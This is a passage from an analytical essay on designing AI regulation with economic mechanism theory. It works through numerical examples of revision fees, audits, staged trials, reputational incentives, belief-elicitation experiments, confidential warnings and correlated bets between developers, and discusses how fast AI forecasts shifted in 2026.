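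Calibrated contracts rely on repetition instead. They start from a simple benchmark contract that would give an agent good incentives but sometimes charge it more than it can pay. The principal adjusts rewards over many periods so that the agent's total stays close to what the benchmark would have paid. Over a long relationship, the adjusted contract performs nearly as well as the benchmark whatever process generates the results, even one with no stable pattern. *Calibrated Incentive Contracts, Supplementary Material* (Chassang, 2013) extends the approach to people who discount the future and to agents who are not fully rational.

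A regulator could use the same idea when a developer cannot pay a revision fee. Suppose a developer owes 30 but can pay only 6. The regulator could carry over the other 24 and withhold the benefit of lighter conditions, worth 3 per model, for the next eight models. This works only if the developer will train many more models and cannot escape the debt by closing down. The guarantee is also only relative to the benchmark, which may be far from the best contract. Because it holds on average over many models, it does not rule out a catastrophe from the first one.

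Mirrokni, Paes Leme and colleagues (2020), in *Non-Clairvoyant Dynamic Mechanism Design*, assume that the seller knows how buyers' values are distributed today but not how they will be distributed tomorrow. Their main example is online advertising, where the death of a celebrity or the launch of a new product can change internet traffic overnight. They solve this problem by keeping an imaginary bank account for each buyer.

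In a simple version with two sales, the seller asks what the first item is worth to the buyer, gives it away free and credits the account with the reported value. Suppose the buyer reports 3.2, and the second item will turn out to be worth anything from 0 to 10 with equal probability. The seller charges 3.2 in advance and then offers the second item at a price of 2. The buyer expects to gain 3.2 from buying at that price, which offsets the advance charge. A different balance would change both the charge and the price, but the expected gain would still equal the charge, so the buyer has no reason to misreport the first value. Including the advance charge, the seller collects 4.8 on average from the second sale, compared with 2.5 from the best single price, and an honest buyer never loses money overall.

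For any number of sales to one buyer, Mirrokni and colleagues mix three methods in equal parts: giving the item away, selling it through the account and selling it at the best one-off price. The mix earns at least a third of what a seller who knew every future distribution could earn. With several buyers, the guarantee is a fifth. No method that ignores future distributions can guarantee more than half, but over many sales the shortfall becomes negligible if values stay within reasonable bounds.

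These fractions measure revenue, which matters little to a safety regulator, and the assumptions fit AI poorly. The seller must still know today's distribution, although *Robust Pricing in Dynamic Mechanism Design* relaxes this by allowing for errors in estimated distributions. Mirrokni and colleagues also assume that a buyer's values are independent from one sale to the next, whereas an early claim about risk is useful mainly because it helps to predict the later assessment. The regulator could still use their method of making honesty safe. It could let an early report change the later terms, provided that it charges the developer an amount equal to any advantage in those terms, whatever the developer goes on to learn.

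Pavan, with Daniel Garrett and Juuso Toikka, instead looks for features that the best contract has under many type processes. They mainly require the process to be ergodic, meaning that an early assessment eventually reveals nothing about later ones. Truthful reporting remains optimal if every developer gets the same small amount of extra deployment in one period, and this change cannot improve a contract that is already the best one. So the average shortfall in deployment must equal the average of the correction that the envelope formula produced earlier, and this correction shrinks to zero over time.

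Restrictions that serve only to limit information rents should therefore fade on average, whatever the ergodic process. If a better early assessment also makes better later ones more likely, average deployment approaches the efficient level from below. A regulator could safely write such easing into its rules, but it would not know how fast to ease them or what to allow any particular developer. Individual developers can be far from the average if the regulator refuses some altogether while others deploy more than is efficient. These models also assume that the contract's designer knows the process, although the economist studying the contract does not need to.

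### Whether planning for the worst is too cautious

The charge and limit greatly reduce the public's gains when the technology is beneficial. In the example, this happens four times out of five, but the developer must still stop at 20 units when it could have reached 100. If the developer learns the truth at the start, the public gets 28 on average, instead of 136 under the tax. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) points out that regulation always creates some harms while reducing others' risks. A worst case that counts only the harms of development may leave out the harm from a drug that nobody discovers or a security flaw that nobody repairs. Koh and Sanguanmoo's model includes such lost benefits, but weights them by the odds implied by the initial estimate.

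The regulator's ignorance is also usually temporary. Malladi (2026) argues in *Robustness in Search and Experimentation* that the option with the best guarantee suits a one-off decision, such as designing an institution that nobody can soon revise. When people can learn from a choice and adapt, they may do better by starting with a different option. For example, a company pricing a new product can try a high price and lower it after seeing the results. An AI regulator can likewise raise a limit that proves too strict, but it cannot undo development that has already happened. A limit that is too loose is therefore harder to correct, which gives the regulator more reason to start low.

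The further development could go, the more caution is reasonable. Suppose the regulator thinks the developer will either learn the truth at the start or receive the weak good news in the last row of the table. If development can reach 100 units, the limit is better than the tax only if the weak good news has a probability above 57 per cent, but at 1,000 units a probability of 7 per cent is enough. A regulator could therefore accept the risk of a misjudged tax if harms stay modest however widely people use a model, but even a small chance of weak good news justifies a hard limit if the model could cause much greater damage.

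## When the developer misjudges its own model or will not revise

The developer may be as wrong about its model as the regulator is, and a truthful report reveals only what the developer believes. Suppose a new model has a 0.5 chance of having a dangerous capability, but its developer sincerely puts the chance at 0.1. With a revision fee of $6 million, the developer expects to gain $2.4 million by claiming low risk, although its true expected gain is zero. At any fee up to $30 million, it makes the same claim as a developer whose model really has a 0.1 chance. If 100 developers of each kind claim low risk, about 60 of the 200 models will be dangerous, but the regulator would expect 20.

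Overconfidence also weakens audits. In the audit example, checking 40 per cent of "safe" reports was enough to make developers report every danger they knew about. But the threat of an audit has no effect on a developer that has missed the danger and believes its own report. If all 50 overconfident developers with dangerous models missed the danger, auditing 40 per cent of their reports would find 20 of the models and leave 30 undetected.

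A developer can also be right on average but too sure of itself. In the earlier example, where developers could buy an exemption from a fee on forecasting errors, such a developer would see no need to buy one. The regulator would then test other projects first.

### A trial that does not depend on beliefs

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) studies a regulator and a developer that disagree in good faith. The paper drops the assumption of a common prior and assumes that the developer is at least as optimistic as society about the harm its model may do. Both sides learn from evidence, but neither changes its mind just because the other disagrees. The regulator does not know how optimistic the developer is. In the first of two periods, the developer can release the model to everyone or try it on a limited number of users, which may produce evidence about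 harm. In the second, it releases the model or withdraws it.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that a model is worth 10 to each user in each period, and the developer charges that amount. If the model is dangerous, it also does harm of 30 per user to the public. The developer puts the chance of danger at 0.1 and the regulator at 0.5, so the regulator expects harm of 15 per user and would not allow a full release without more evidence. A trial on a share s of users reveals whether the model is dangerous with probability s^0.2.

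The regulator could charge the developer for any harm the model does. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that this leads to the best decisions if the two share the same beliefs. But here the developer expects to pay only 3 per user, so it releases the model to everyone at once. Multiplying the charge by five would raise the expected payment to 15, but the regulator would have to know how optimistic this developer was to choose that multiplier. If the charge cannot exceed the developer's revenue of 10 per user, the charge fails even when the two share the same beliefs. A developer that put the chance of danger at 0.5 would expect to pay 5 and still release the model.

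The regulator could instead charge for the harm it expects, starting at 15 per user and changing the amount if evidence arrives. The developer would no longer release the model to everyone straight away, because it would lose 5 on each user. But it would run too large a trial. It is 90 per cent sure that good evidence would lead to a profitable release, so it values the evidence at 9 per potential user, while the regulator values it at 5. The regulator wants the trial that maximises

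5s^0.2 − 5s,

which covers 13 per cent of users. The developer maximises

9s^0.2 − 5s,

and chooses 28 per cent. A further charge for the developer's excess optimism would correct this, but the regulator would again need to know the developer's belief. If it asked, the developer would pretend to be more pessimistic to reduce the charge.

The solution is a two-stage rule. The regulator first allows either immediate release or a limited trial up to a maximum size. After both sides have seen the results, it approves the AI model or orders its withdrawal. In the example, the maximum is 13 per cent of users. Every developer in the theoretical model is at least as optimistic as society and would like a larger trial, so they all choose the maximum. The regulator gets the trial it wants without learning what any developer believes. It also makes each decision when the time comes, so developers do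 not have to trust a long-term promise.

The table compares the rules by total expected gain per potential user over both periods, including the harm to the public.

| Rule | Users reached in the first period | Gain if the chance of danger is 0.5 | Gain if it is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 100% | −10 | 14 |
| Charge for actual harm | 100% | 0 | 16 |
| Charge for expected harm | 28% | 2.5 | 8.9 |
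| Two-stage rule | 13% | 2.7 | 7.0 |

Guerreiro and colleagues judge the outcome by society's beliefs, which makes the two-stage rule best. But if the developer's estimate is correct, the rule gives up more than half of the possible gain. They accept that charging for actual harm works well when developers know much more than regulators and the two sides do not disagree much. The ranking also depends on how economists model the problem. An earlier version by Teles, Guerreiro and Rebelo (2023) found that neither approval nor mandatory testing was enough, and favoured combining tests with liability.

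In this model, an early claim of 0.1 shows that the developer is optimistic but gives the regulator no information about the AI model itself. A real developer's estimate probably reflects both private evidence and optimism, and the regulator cannot separate the two from the number alone. It would learn more by asking for the test results behind the claim.

The two-stage rule relies on the trial to produce evidence that the developer cannot hide or distort. It assumes that the chance of learning something depends only on the number of users, although some uncertainty may remain afterwards. In practice, the developer chooses the users and sees their activity first. Guerreiro and colleagues cite the restricted release of Claude Mythos as an example. But Anthropic chose partners who would use the model for defence, and their experience may not show what the general public would do with it.

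The analysis also assumes that harm grows in proportion to the number of users and stops when the developer withdraws its AI model. A trial with few users is not a small risk if one of them could cause a catastrophe. If a release cannot be reversed, the regulator should compare the benefit with the harm it expects, and in the example it would forbid release. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, is irreversible because nobody can recall the copies. Finally, a developer that was more pessimistic than society and bore some of the harm itself might run too small a trial, and a maximum size would not make it run a larger one.

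### Bold claims and small revisions

A developer that understands new evidence may still be reluctant to admit it has changed its mind. In *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, Prendergast and Stole (1996) study a manager who invests in a project over time and wants to look like a fast learner. The manager at first exaggerates their information, but later becomes too conservative and will not change the investment when new information arrives.

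An example with honest forecasts of a test score shows why observers might encourage this. Suppose everyone initially expects a model to score 2 on a test of dangerous capabilities, with a standard deviation of 1 point. Early private tests remove 80 per cent of the variance for a skilled developer and 40 per cent for an unskilled one. Later tests reveal the exact score to both. The table gives the standard deviation of the changes in each developer's forecast, which measures their typical size.

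| Developer | First change from the public forecast | Later revision |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 0.9 points | 0.4 points |
| Unskilled | 0.6 points | 0.8 points |

A regulator that knew this pattern would take a bold first claim and a small revision as signs of skill. Both developers would then have a reason to exaggerate their first claims and play down later news.

Revising a prediction can instead be a sign of skill, if an unskilled developer learns nothing from its later tests and so has no reason to revise. *Timing of Predictions in Dynamic Cheap Talk* (Smirnov and Starkov, 2026) cites a model in which changing a prediction signals competence, as well as studies of financial analysts who made more extreme predictions as they became established. A regulator therefore cannot assume that every developer will grow more cautious with time.

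Halac and Kremer's *Experimenting with Career Concerns* examines managers who learn privately about a project and may take too long to quit because admitting failure would harm their reputation. In the paper's main setting, this distortion tends to grow with the project's expected quality. A developer might therefore be slowest to report bad news about its most promising model.

Smirnov and Starkov study analysts who can each make one prediction about a future event, at any time before it happens. Some analysts are experts, who may learn the answer over time, and others are quacks, who never do. The public cannot tell them apart, and each analyst cares about their reputation throughout. The table is for a two-period version in which half the analysts are experts and an expert who does not yet know the answer has an even chance of learning it in each period. In this version, the value of a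 reputation rises with the square of the odds that the analyst is an expert.

| Analyst's choice | Chance that the analyst is an expert, before the outcome | Chance after a correct prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Predict in period 1 | 49% | 66% |
| Say nothing in period 1 | 51% | – |
| Predict in period 2 | 47% | 64% |
| Say nothing in either period | 56% | – |

Any prediction harms the analyst's reputation at first, and a late one harms it more. A wrong prediction exposes the analyst as a quack. An expert who already knows the answer will speak immediately only if an early correct prediction is rewarded more than a late one. That reward would lead all quacks to guess early if silence didn't improve their reputation.

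Each analyst can predict only once, so the result applies more directly to a developer's late first warning than to a revision of an earlier claim. The result also holds only if an outstanding reputation is worth far more than a good one. Otherwise, all predictions come on a single date, and predicting can improve an analyst's reputation. Smirnov and Starkov note that predictions may also be more informative when they all come on one date. This is a reason for an AI regulator to set the dates of the early claim and the update, and to require both from every developer, including those with nothing new to report.

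### When a revision fee adds to the reluctance

A revision fee that rises with the size of the reported change makes developers more reluctant to revise. In the earlier example, a developer whose belief had moved from 10 to 30 per cent reported only 20, because it also had to pay a fee for departing from its early report. If the change also damaged its reputation by an amount equivalent to the fee, it would report about 17 per cent. If the fee depended on an audit result instead, the developer would report 20 per cent again, because only the loss of reputation would discourage it from revising.

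Reputation can also encourage honesty if a developer loses sufficiently more of it by being caught than by admitting the danger. In the audit example with a fee of 6, a developer with a dangerous model loses 16 by reporting it and 40 if an audit exposes it. Suppose the developer also loses 4 in reputation when it reports the danger. If it loses the same amount of reputation when exposed, the audit rate must rise from 0.40 to 0.45 to keep it honest. If it loses 20, the rate can fall to 0.33. The rate stays at 0.40 if it loses 10, two and a half times the reputational loss from reporting.

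The regulator could increase this difference by keeping revisions confidential if the developer makes them promptly, and publishing any concealment an audit uncovers. It could also ask someone other than the author of the early claim to write the update. That person would have less personal reputation at stake, although they might still want to protect a colleague or the company.

### When explaining the rule makes reports worse

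Even people with no reputation to protect may misreport because of how they respond to the payment rule. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested a scoring rule that pays in lottery tickets. In each of ten rounds, they told students the probability that a computer had selected a red urn instead of a blue one, then asked them to report it, so the students had already been given the correct answer.

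A student who reported a probability q that the urn was red had a 1 − (1 − q)² chance of winning $8 if it was red and a 1 − q² chance if it was blue. Danz and colleagues told every group that accurate reporting gave the best chance of winning, but varied how much else they explained. Each group had about 60 students.

| Explanation of the payment rule | False reports | False reports when the probability was not 50% |
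|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gives the best chance of winning | 21.7% | 20.3% |
| The same, with a description of how the draw works | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| The same, with the exact chances of winning | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, with a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |

Of the students who were shown the exact chances, 15 per cent reported accurately in every round, compared with 50 per cent of those who had only the basic assurance. Another group received the exact chances as feedback after each round. Its rate of false reports rose from 21.7 per cent in the first two rounds to 34.2 per cent in the last two.

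Students who misreported tended to give probabilities closer to 50 per cent than the true ones. A student who knew that the probability of red was 80 per cent could report 70 per cent. This reduced the chance of winning from 96 to 91 per cent if the urn was red, but raised it from 36 to 51 per cent if it was blue. Overall, the chance of winning fell only from 84 to 83 per cent. Some students may have misunderstood how the two chances combine, which would explain why the calculator helped. Others seem to have wanted protection against the less likely colour. The students' attitudes to risk did not predict who misreported.

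The ordinary quadratic rule did no better. When the probability was not 50 per cent, 39.2 per cent of reports were false with full information about the payments and 25.6 per cent without full information. Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa confirmed the bias towards the centre in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, but they reanalysed the original data, so their work does not show whether other participants would behave the same way. Danz and colleagues (2024) conclude in a later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, that the most popular methods of eliciting beliefs discourage truthful reports.

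This bias can hide real differences between people. Danz and colleagues repeated a study in which men were more confident than women of winning a competition. When participants did not know the exact payment chances, men put their chance of coming first about 15 percentage points higher than women who had performed equally well. When participants knew the exact chances, the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant. A regulator could similarly conclude that an optimistic developer and a pessimistic one hold much the same view.

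For rare harms, the bias would lead developers to report more risk than they believe their models pose. A developer that put the risk at 1 per cent could report 11 per cent and lose only one percentage point of its overall chance of winning. If the regulator allowed release only when the reported risk was 10 per cent or less, it would refuse the model. A developer that stood to profit from release would also have an incentive to understate the risk, and the regulator would not know which effect was stronger.

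A frontier developer has lawyers and analysts who can work out the best report, so it may make fewer mistakes than the students did. But the regulator cannot improve reports by keeping the payment rule secret, because a company must be able to find out what penalties it faces. The regulator could test the form in advance on people who do similar work and compare their reports with known probabilities.

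A simpler question may also help. The original competition study asked people to guess their rank and paid them if they were right. Danz and colleagues point out that this is easier to explain and leaves no room for hedging. A choice between low and high risk is similarly simple, but a cautious developer can still hedge by claiming high risk. At a fee of 6, the optimist has a 90 per cent chance of gaining 3 and a 10 per cent chance of losing 3 if it claims low risk, but is certain to get zero if it claims high risk.

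### Whose belief the company reports

So far, the developer has had a single belief, but people within a company may disagree. Suppose its safety staff put the chance of a dangerous capability at 0.5 and its executives put it at 0.1. At a revision fee of 15, the cut-off for a low-risk claim is 0.2, so the executives would claim low risk and the safety staff would claim high risk. A simple average of 0.3 also leads to a high-risk claim, but giving the executives' view 80 per cent of the weight lowers the average to 0.18, which leads to a low-risk claim.

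Neither claim would necessarily be a lie, so a penalty for dishonesty might not apply. A company could wait to see which internal estimate was more convenient and then adopt it. To prevent this, the regulator could require the company to say before testing begins who will make the official estimate, and to file any serious dissent alongside the estimate. Staff might respond by putting fewer doubts in writing, so the regulator would also need a way for them to report confidentially.

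The person who signs the report may not know what others have found. Suppose news of a dangerous capability must pass through three managers, each of whom passes it on 80 per cent of the time. It then reaches the executives in 51 per cent of cases. In the rest, they may sincerely report that the model is safe. A large penalty gives the company a reason to improve its internal reporting, but it cannot make executives disclose what they have never heard. If the testing team could report directly to the regulator, the news would not depend on managers passing it on.

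The company and its staff may also have different incentives. The company pays the revision fee, while a manager may lose a bonus or a promotion by delaying a release. Raising the fee from 6 to 15 does not change the manager's incentives unless the company passes some of it on to them. The company could do this by tying bonuses to forecast accuracy, or by delaying them until auditors have checked the model.

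The regulator could ask several employees for separate forecasts and score each one, but employees who own shares also profit from a release. Suppose a favourable forecast would secure approval and raise the value of an employee's shares by $100,000. If the employee believes the risk is 15 per cent but reports 10, then by the earlier calculation the scoring rule would need a scale of $40 million to deter the misreport. If the forecast had only a one in a hundred chance of deciding approval, a scale of $400,000 would be enough. Separate forecasts are therefore more useful as one source of evidence among many than as a direct test for approval.

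Disagreement within a company can be informative. If the safety staff and the executives have seen the same results and still put the risk at 0.5 and 0.1, the results probably leave much uncertainty about it. The regulator can limit the release to a trial without first deciding which group is right, provided that the developer can still withdraw the model.

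## When aims, rivals and technology change

A developer may file its update many months after its early claim. By then it may have a new owner, a closer rival or a different way of training models. The theory assumes a stationary developer, which rules out such changes. Its aims must be stationary, meaning that a given combination of assessment, permission and payment is worth the same to it in every period. Its learning must also be stationary, meaning that the type process Fₜ(θₜ | θₜ₋₁) is the same function in every period. The assessment itself can still change a lot. Under the autoregressive process, for example, learning is stationary as long as φ and the distribution of the shocks stay the same.

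Much of dynamic mechanism theory does not require either part if the designer knows in advance how things will change. Suppose φ is 0.9 in the first year and 0.5 in the second. A head start shrinks to 0.9 of its original size after one year and 0.45 after two, and the regulator can use these numbers in the envelope formula. Tian even allows an AI agent's objective to change over time, along with its abilities and beliefs, under rules that the designer fixes at the start. But if the regulator did not know about the change and expected φ to stay at 0.9, it would use 0.81 for the second year instead of 0.45 and restrict deployment too much.

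### What a delay costs

In the audit example, a developer that reports a dangerous capability has to add safeguards that cost $10 million, much of which could come from delaying release. If a rival launches a similar product, each month of delay loses more customers, and the safeguards might cost $18 million. With the $6 million revision fee, reporting the danger would then cost $24 million, and the audit rate needed to deter hiding it would rise from 40 to 60 per cent. If the regulator still audits only 40 per cent of "safe" reports, hiding the danger costs $16 million on average, which is less than reporting it.

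When a rival launches a model, the regulator can see it and respond by auditing more often. But it may not see that a developer is running out of money, or that a new owner plans to sell the company before any penalty falls due. A developer in either position has no reason to disclose it, because the regulator would respond with more audits. Priorities can also shift inside a company, as when OpenAI disbanded a team that managed long-term risks.

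### Warnings that rivals can read

Rivals also read what a developer publishes. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has verified evidence of a dangerous capability and can either publish a warning or stay silent. A warning lets defenders protect themselves, for example by repairing vulnerable software, which reduces the risk of an accident that would also hurt the laboratory. But dangerous capabilities are more common in advanced projects, so a warning also suggests to a rival that the laboratory is ahead. If the rival responds by speeding up its research, an accident becomes more likely and the laboratory may lose its lead. Advanced laboratories stay silent more often because they have more to lose from this response.

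In Ding's numerical example, 70 per cent of laboratories with dangerous findings are advanced. After a warning, the rival gains 4 by speeding up if the laboratory is advanced and loses 6 if it is not, so it speeds up only if it thinks the laboratory is at least 60 per cent likely to be advanced. If the rival never sped up after warnings, both kinds of laboratory would warn equally often. A laboratory that warned would then be 70 per cent likely to be advanced, and the rival would want to speed up. If the rival always sped up, so many advanced laboratories would stay silent that speeding up would no longer be worthwhile. The rival therefore speeds up after some warnings and ignores others.

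The table shows what happens when the regulator pays laboratories to publish warnings. The last column compares accident risk with the risk when nobody can warn.

| Reward for a warning | Advanced laboratories that warn | Other laboratories that warn | Warnings that provoke acceleration | Change in accident risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 5% | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.725 | 11% | 18% | 38% | −0.039 |
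| 3.25 | 18% | 28% | 61% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 33% | 50% | 100% | +0.077 |

A larger reward produces more warnings, and each is more likely to provoke acceleration. In the first three rows, the chance that a warning comes from an advanced laboratory stays at exactly 60 per cent. A regulator that checked only the content and source of warnings would therefore not notice that the race had sped up. Without a reward, voluntary warnings always make accidents less likely in this model, because a laboratory accepts the burden of warning only if it expects the warning to prevent more harm than it provokes. A reward can persuade laboratories to warn even when they do not expect this. Here, rewards above 4.2 make warnings harmful on balance.

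Ding then adds a confidential channel, which reaches fewer defenders but is hidden from the rival. With a reward of 3.25 for either kind of report, the share of public warnings that provoke acceleration falls from 61 to 8 per cent. Accident risk falls by 0.16 percentage points, more than six times as much as before. About a third of the advanced laboratories that report use the confidential channel, and the rest still warn publicly because the rival now rarely responds.

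Unlike these warnings, an audited update is compulsory. If every laboratory had to publish its dangerous findings, 70 per cent of the reports would come from advanced laboratories and the rival would always speed up. By Ding's numbers, each report would lower the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points through better defences and raise it by 4 through faster research. A confidential report to the same defenders would lower the chance without raising it. This is a strong reason to keep updates from rivals, although the conditions that follow an update may reveal it, since competitors can guess why a developer has suddenly limited a model to vetted partners.

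Some evidence suggests that developers worry about disclosures speeding up their rivals. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its October assessment, and said it aimed to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing. The evidence that rivals respond to news of progress elsewhere is weaker. Ding cites OpenAI's report that it began a targeted effort on a famous mathematical problem within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. OpenAI also expanded its programme of restricted access to cybersecurity tools soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but we cannot tell from public records whether the announcement was the reason. The model's prediction also reverses if the laboratory's lead is too large to overcome, because news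 of it would then discourage the rival.

### Why more developers may tell the regulator less

*Regulating an Innovative Industry* (Callander and Li, 2024) explains why a regulator may get worse advice from competing developers as their number grows, even though each is an expert on the technology. In the paper's model, a regulator decides whether to allow a new technology. One firm, the incumbent, leads the existing market, and the others hope to replace it. The firms know how good every new product would be, and the best product wins the whole market. They can recommend a decision but cannot prove what they say.

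An incumbent with no competitors recommends the technology only if it improves on the existing product, which is what the regulator wants to know. An incumbent with competitors must also expect to win the new market, so it won't recommend a beneficial technology that would put it out of business. Entrants earn nothing unless the regulator approves the technology, so an entrant that expects to win recommends approval even if its product is harmful. The regulator therefore can't learn from that entrant's recommendation whether the product is safe.

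Suppose each firm's new product has an even chance of being better than the existing one. The regulator is so averse to harm that it approves the technology only on the incumbent's advice.

| Number of firms | Chance that the best new product is an improvement | Chance that the incumbent recommends approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 38% |
| 5 | 97% | 19% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 10% |

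A regulator that tolerates more risk will approve the technology by default when there are enough firms. It then changes its mind only if no entrant recommends approval. Each additional firm makes that less likely, so the regulator learns about fewer of the harmful products. Callander and Li's historical example is RCA, the leading American radio company of the 1930s, which warned the regulator that FM broadcasts would interfere with AM radio and television. The resulting restrictions delayed FM by well over a decade. An AI regulator should be careful when an established developer warns about a method that mainly benefits newcomers.

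One of Callander and Li's remedies is to give the incumbent a temporary monopoly in the new market, so that it gains something from recommending a technology that will later displace it. Protecting the leading AI developer from competition would be a large concession in return for its advice. The regulator may not need to make it, because Callander and Li leave out payments, binding promises and hard evidence, all of which the three-step proposal includes. They also note that with three or more firms, there is an outcome in which every firm tells the truth and the regulator can spot any single firm that does not. They set this outcome aside because it depends on firms lobbying when they have nothing to gain, but a regulator that can require answers and pay for them has less reason to dismiss it.

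### Checking developers against one another

Payments can make such comparisons very powerful. *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (Cremer and McLean, 1988) identifies when a seller can use bidders' private information about each other to design an auction that earns as much on average as if the seller knew exactly what each bidder would pay. According to *Detectability, Duality, and Surplus Extraction* (2019), even an arbitrarily small correlation between people's private information is typically enough to remove virtually all information rents.

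Suppose two developers use similar training methods, so whether one is an optimist or a pessimist, the other has a 0.6 chance of being the same. Lighter conditions are worth 3 to an optimist but 5 to a pessimist, because the skills that make the pessimist's model dangerous also make it more profitable. A simple charge cannot separate them, since the pessimist is willing to pay more. The regulator instead charges 3 for a low-risk claim and adds a bet, in which the claimant receives 4 if the other developer also claims low risk and pays 6 if the other claims high risk.

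If the other developer is honest, the optimist breaks even on the bet (0.6 × 4 = 0.4 × 6) and gains nothing overall. The pessimist would lose 2 on average, cancelling the 2 it would otherwise gain from the lighter conditions after paying the charge. The bet therefore removes both developers' reason to lie without the regulator testing a model or leaving them any rent. Fees based only on a developer's own report could not do this.

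The bet must be much larger when the developers are less likely to agree. If the chance that they agree is 0.55, the reward must be 9 and the penalty 11. At 0.51, they must be 49 and 51, but the regulator in the audit example could collect at most 40. Danau and Vinella (2016), in *On the optimal use of correlated information in contractual design*, call the size of these punishments a serious drawback when liability is limited. *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (2018) adds risk aversion, budget constraints, collusion and competition to the reasons such schemes may fail.

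Collusion is a particular danger because the bet rewards matching claims, whether or not they are honest. If two pessimists both claim low risk, each gains 6, with 2 coming from the lighter conditions after the charge and 4 from the bet. They do not need a secret deal, because a pessimist that expects the other to claim low risk does best by claiming it too. *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (Laffont and Martimort, 2000) shows that the possibility of collusion removes the sharp advantage a principal would otherwise get from a slight correlation. The principal has to accept some inefficiency, which disappears only as the correlation becomes almost perfect.

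The regulator must also know the correlation accurately. *Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling* (2014) reports criticism of Cremer and McLean's auction for assuming that both the seller and the buyers know the exact distribution of values. Suppose the developers' true chance of agreement is 0.55 but the regulator still offers 4 and 6. An optimist that expects the other developer to be honest then loses 0.5 by claiming low risk, while a pessimist gains 0.5 by the same claim, so the optimist would claim high risk and the pessimist low risk.

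Developers can change the correlation by choosing different training methods or tests. Obara (2019) shows that a principal may be unable to extract the full surplus when people's actions affect the distribution of their private information, as when bidders decide whether to pay to learn more about an object.

Comparing a claim with evidence avoids some of these problems. Danau and Vinella point out that the correlated signal can be another firm's market performance or an audit result. If an audit found a dangerous capability in one developer's model, the regulator could first check "safe" reports from developers using similar methods. Two developers that agreed to claim low risk could not control the audit result.

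### How quickly a fee can go out of date

A regulator would have to estimate most of these probabilities from past models. In 2026, even specialists' forecasts of AI progress changed sharply within months. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress was at about 65 per cent of the pace in a scenario both had helped to write. A July update raised this to about 75 per cent. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder, defined as AI that a leading company would choose to keep over all its human software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely changed.

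In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone had raised the pace to 1.7 times its historical level. Less than three months earlier, the probability of this was below 4 per cent even under their most aggressive model. METR's estimate is uncertain, since METR would not have been surprised by any overall pace from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. But if forecasters who follow AI full-time can be this surprised, a regulator that sets fees once a year will be too.

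A single model can also jump ahead without changing the trend. *Over eight months of progress in two* examines one such jump, by Claude Mythos Preview. A comment on that analysis quotes Anthropic's finding that on a capability index, another model, Claude Opus 4.7, was only about one point above the earlier trend of 13.6 points a year. A regulator that raised its estimates for every new model because of Mythos Preview would have overestimated Opus 4.7.

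The two-developer example shows how this could affect a revision fee. Suppose the odds that a new model has the dangerous capability double every six months at the historical pace, or every three months at twice that pace. The developers know this, but the regulator keeps the fee it set at the start. The table gives the range of fees that would separate an optimist from a pessimist if lighter conditions are worth 3 to both.

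| Time since the regulator set the fee | Historical pace | Twice the historical pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 6 to 30 | 6 to 30 |
| 6 months | 4.5 to 16.5 | 3.8 to 9.8 |
| 12 months | 3.8 to 9.8 | 3.2 to 4.7 |

After six months, a fee of 15 still works at the historical pace but fails at the faster one. The optimist would then expect to pay 4.6 for conditions worth only 3, so both developers would claim high risk. A fee of 6 lasts longer, but also fails within a year at the faster pace. Better safety methods could instead raise the range of workable fees by making the capability rarer, in which case a low fee would fail first.

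### Shorter commitments

The simplest response is to set fees for a shorter period. In the example, a fee of 15 works for about seven months at the historical pace and three and a half at twice that pace, so the regulator could revise it every three months. Even a month can matter. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) says that the report's delay of up to a month would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long.

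But a claim that expires along with the fee binds the developer much less. A developer that discovers bad news near the end of the period can wait for the claim to expire and then make a new high-risk claim, which carries no fee. This prospect weakens the fee from the start, just as a possible postponement by legislators does. At each renewal, the regulator can use what it has learned to tighten the terms, but developers can lobby for weaker ones. *Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025) describes how the industry around a new technology becomes an interest group as it grows, so later renewals may favour the developers.

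The regulator can avoid much of this by attaching the claim to a model instead of a date. The fee in force when a model's training began would apply to that model until the developer filed its update, and any new fee would apply only to later models. A change in the odds after the early claim does not undermine the update, because whether the developer reports a danger it has found depends on what it would lose by reporting or hiding it, and no longer on how likely the danger was. But the developer bears the risk that the odds worsen unexpectedly. The regulator would also need a rule for when a modified model counts as a new one, or developers could escape a fee by renaming the model.

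### Reopening the terms when capabilities change

A longer commitment could include a trigger that reopens its terms when a measure of capability passes a stated level. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a similar use of measurements. As Kaplan describes it, laboratories would adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measures. Each would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

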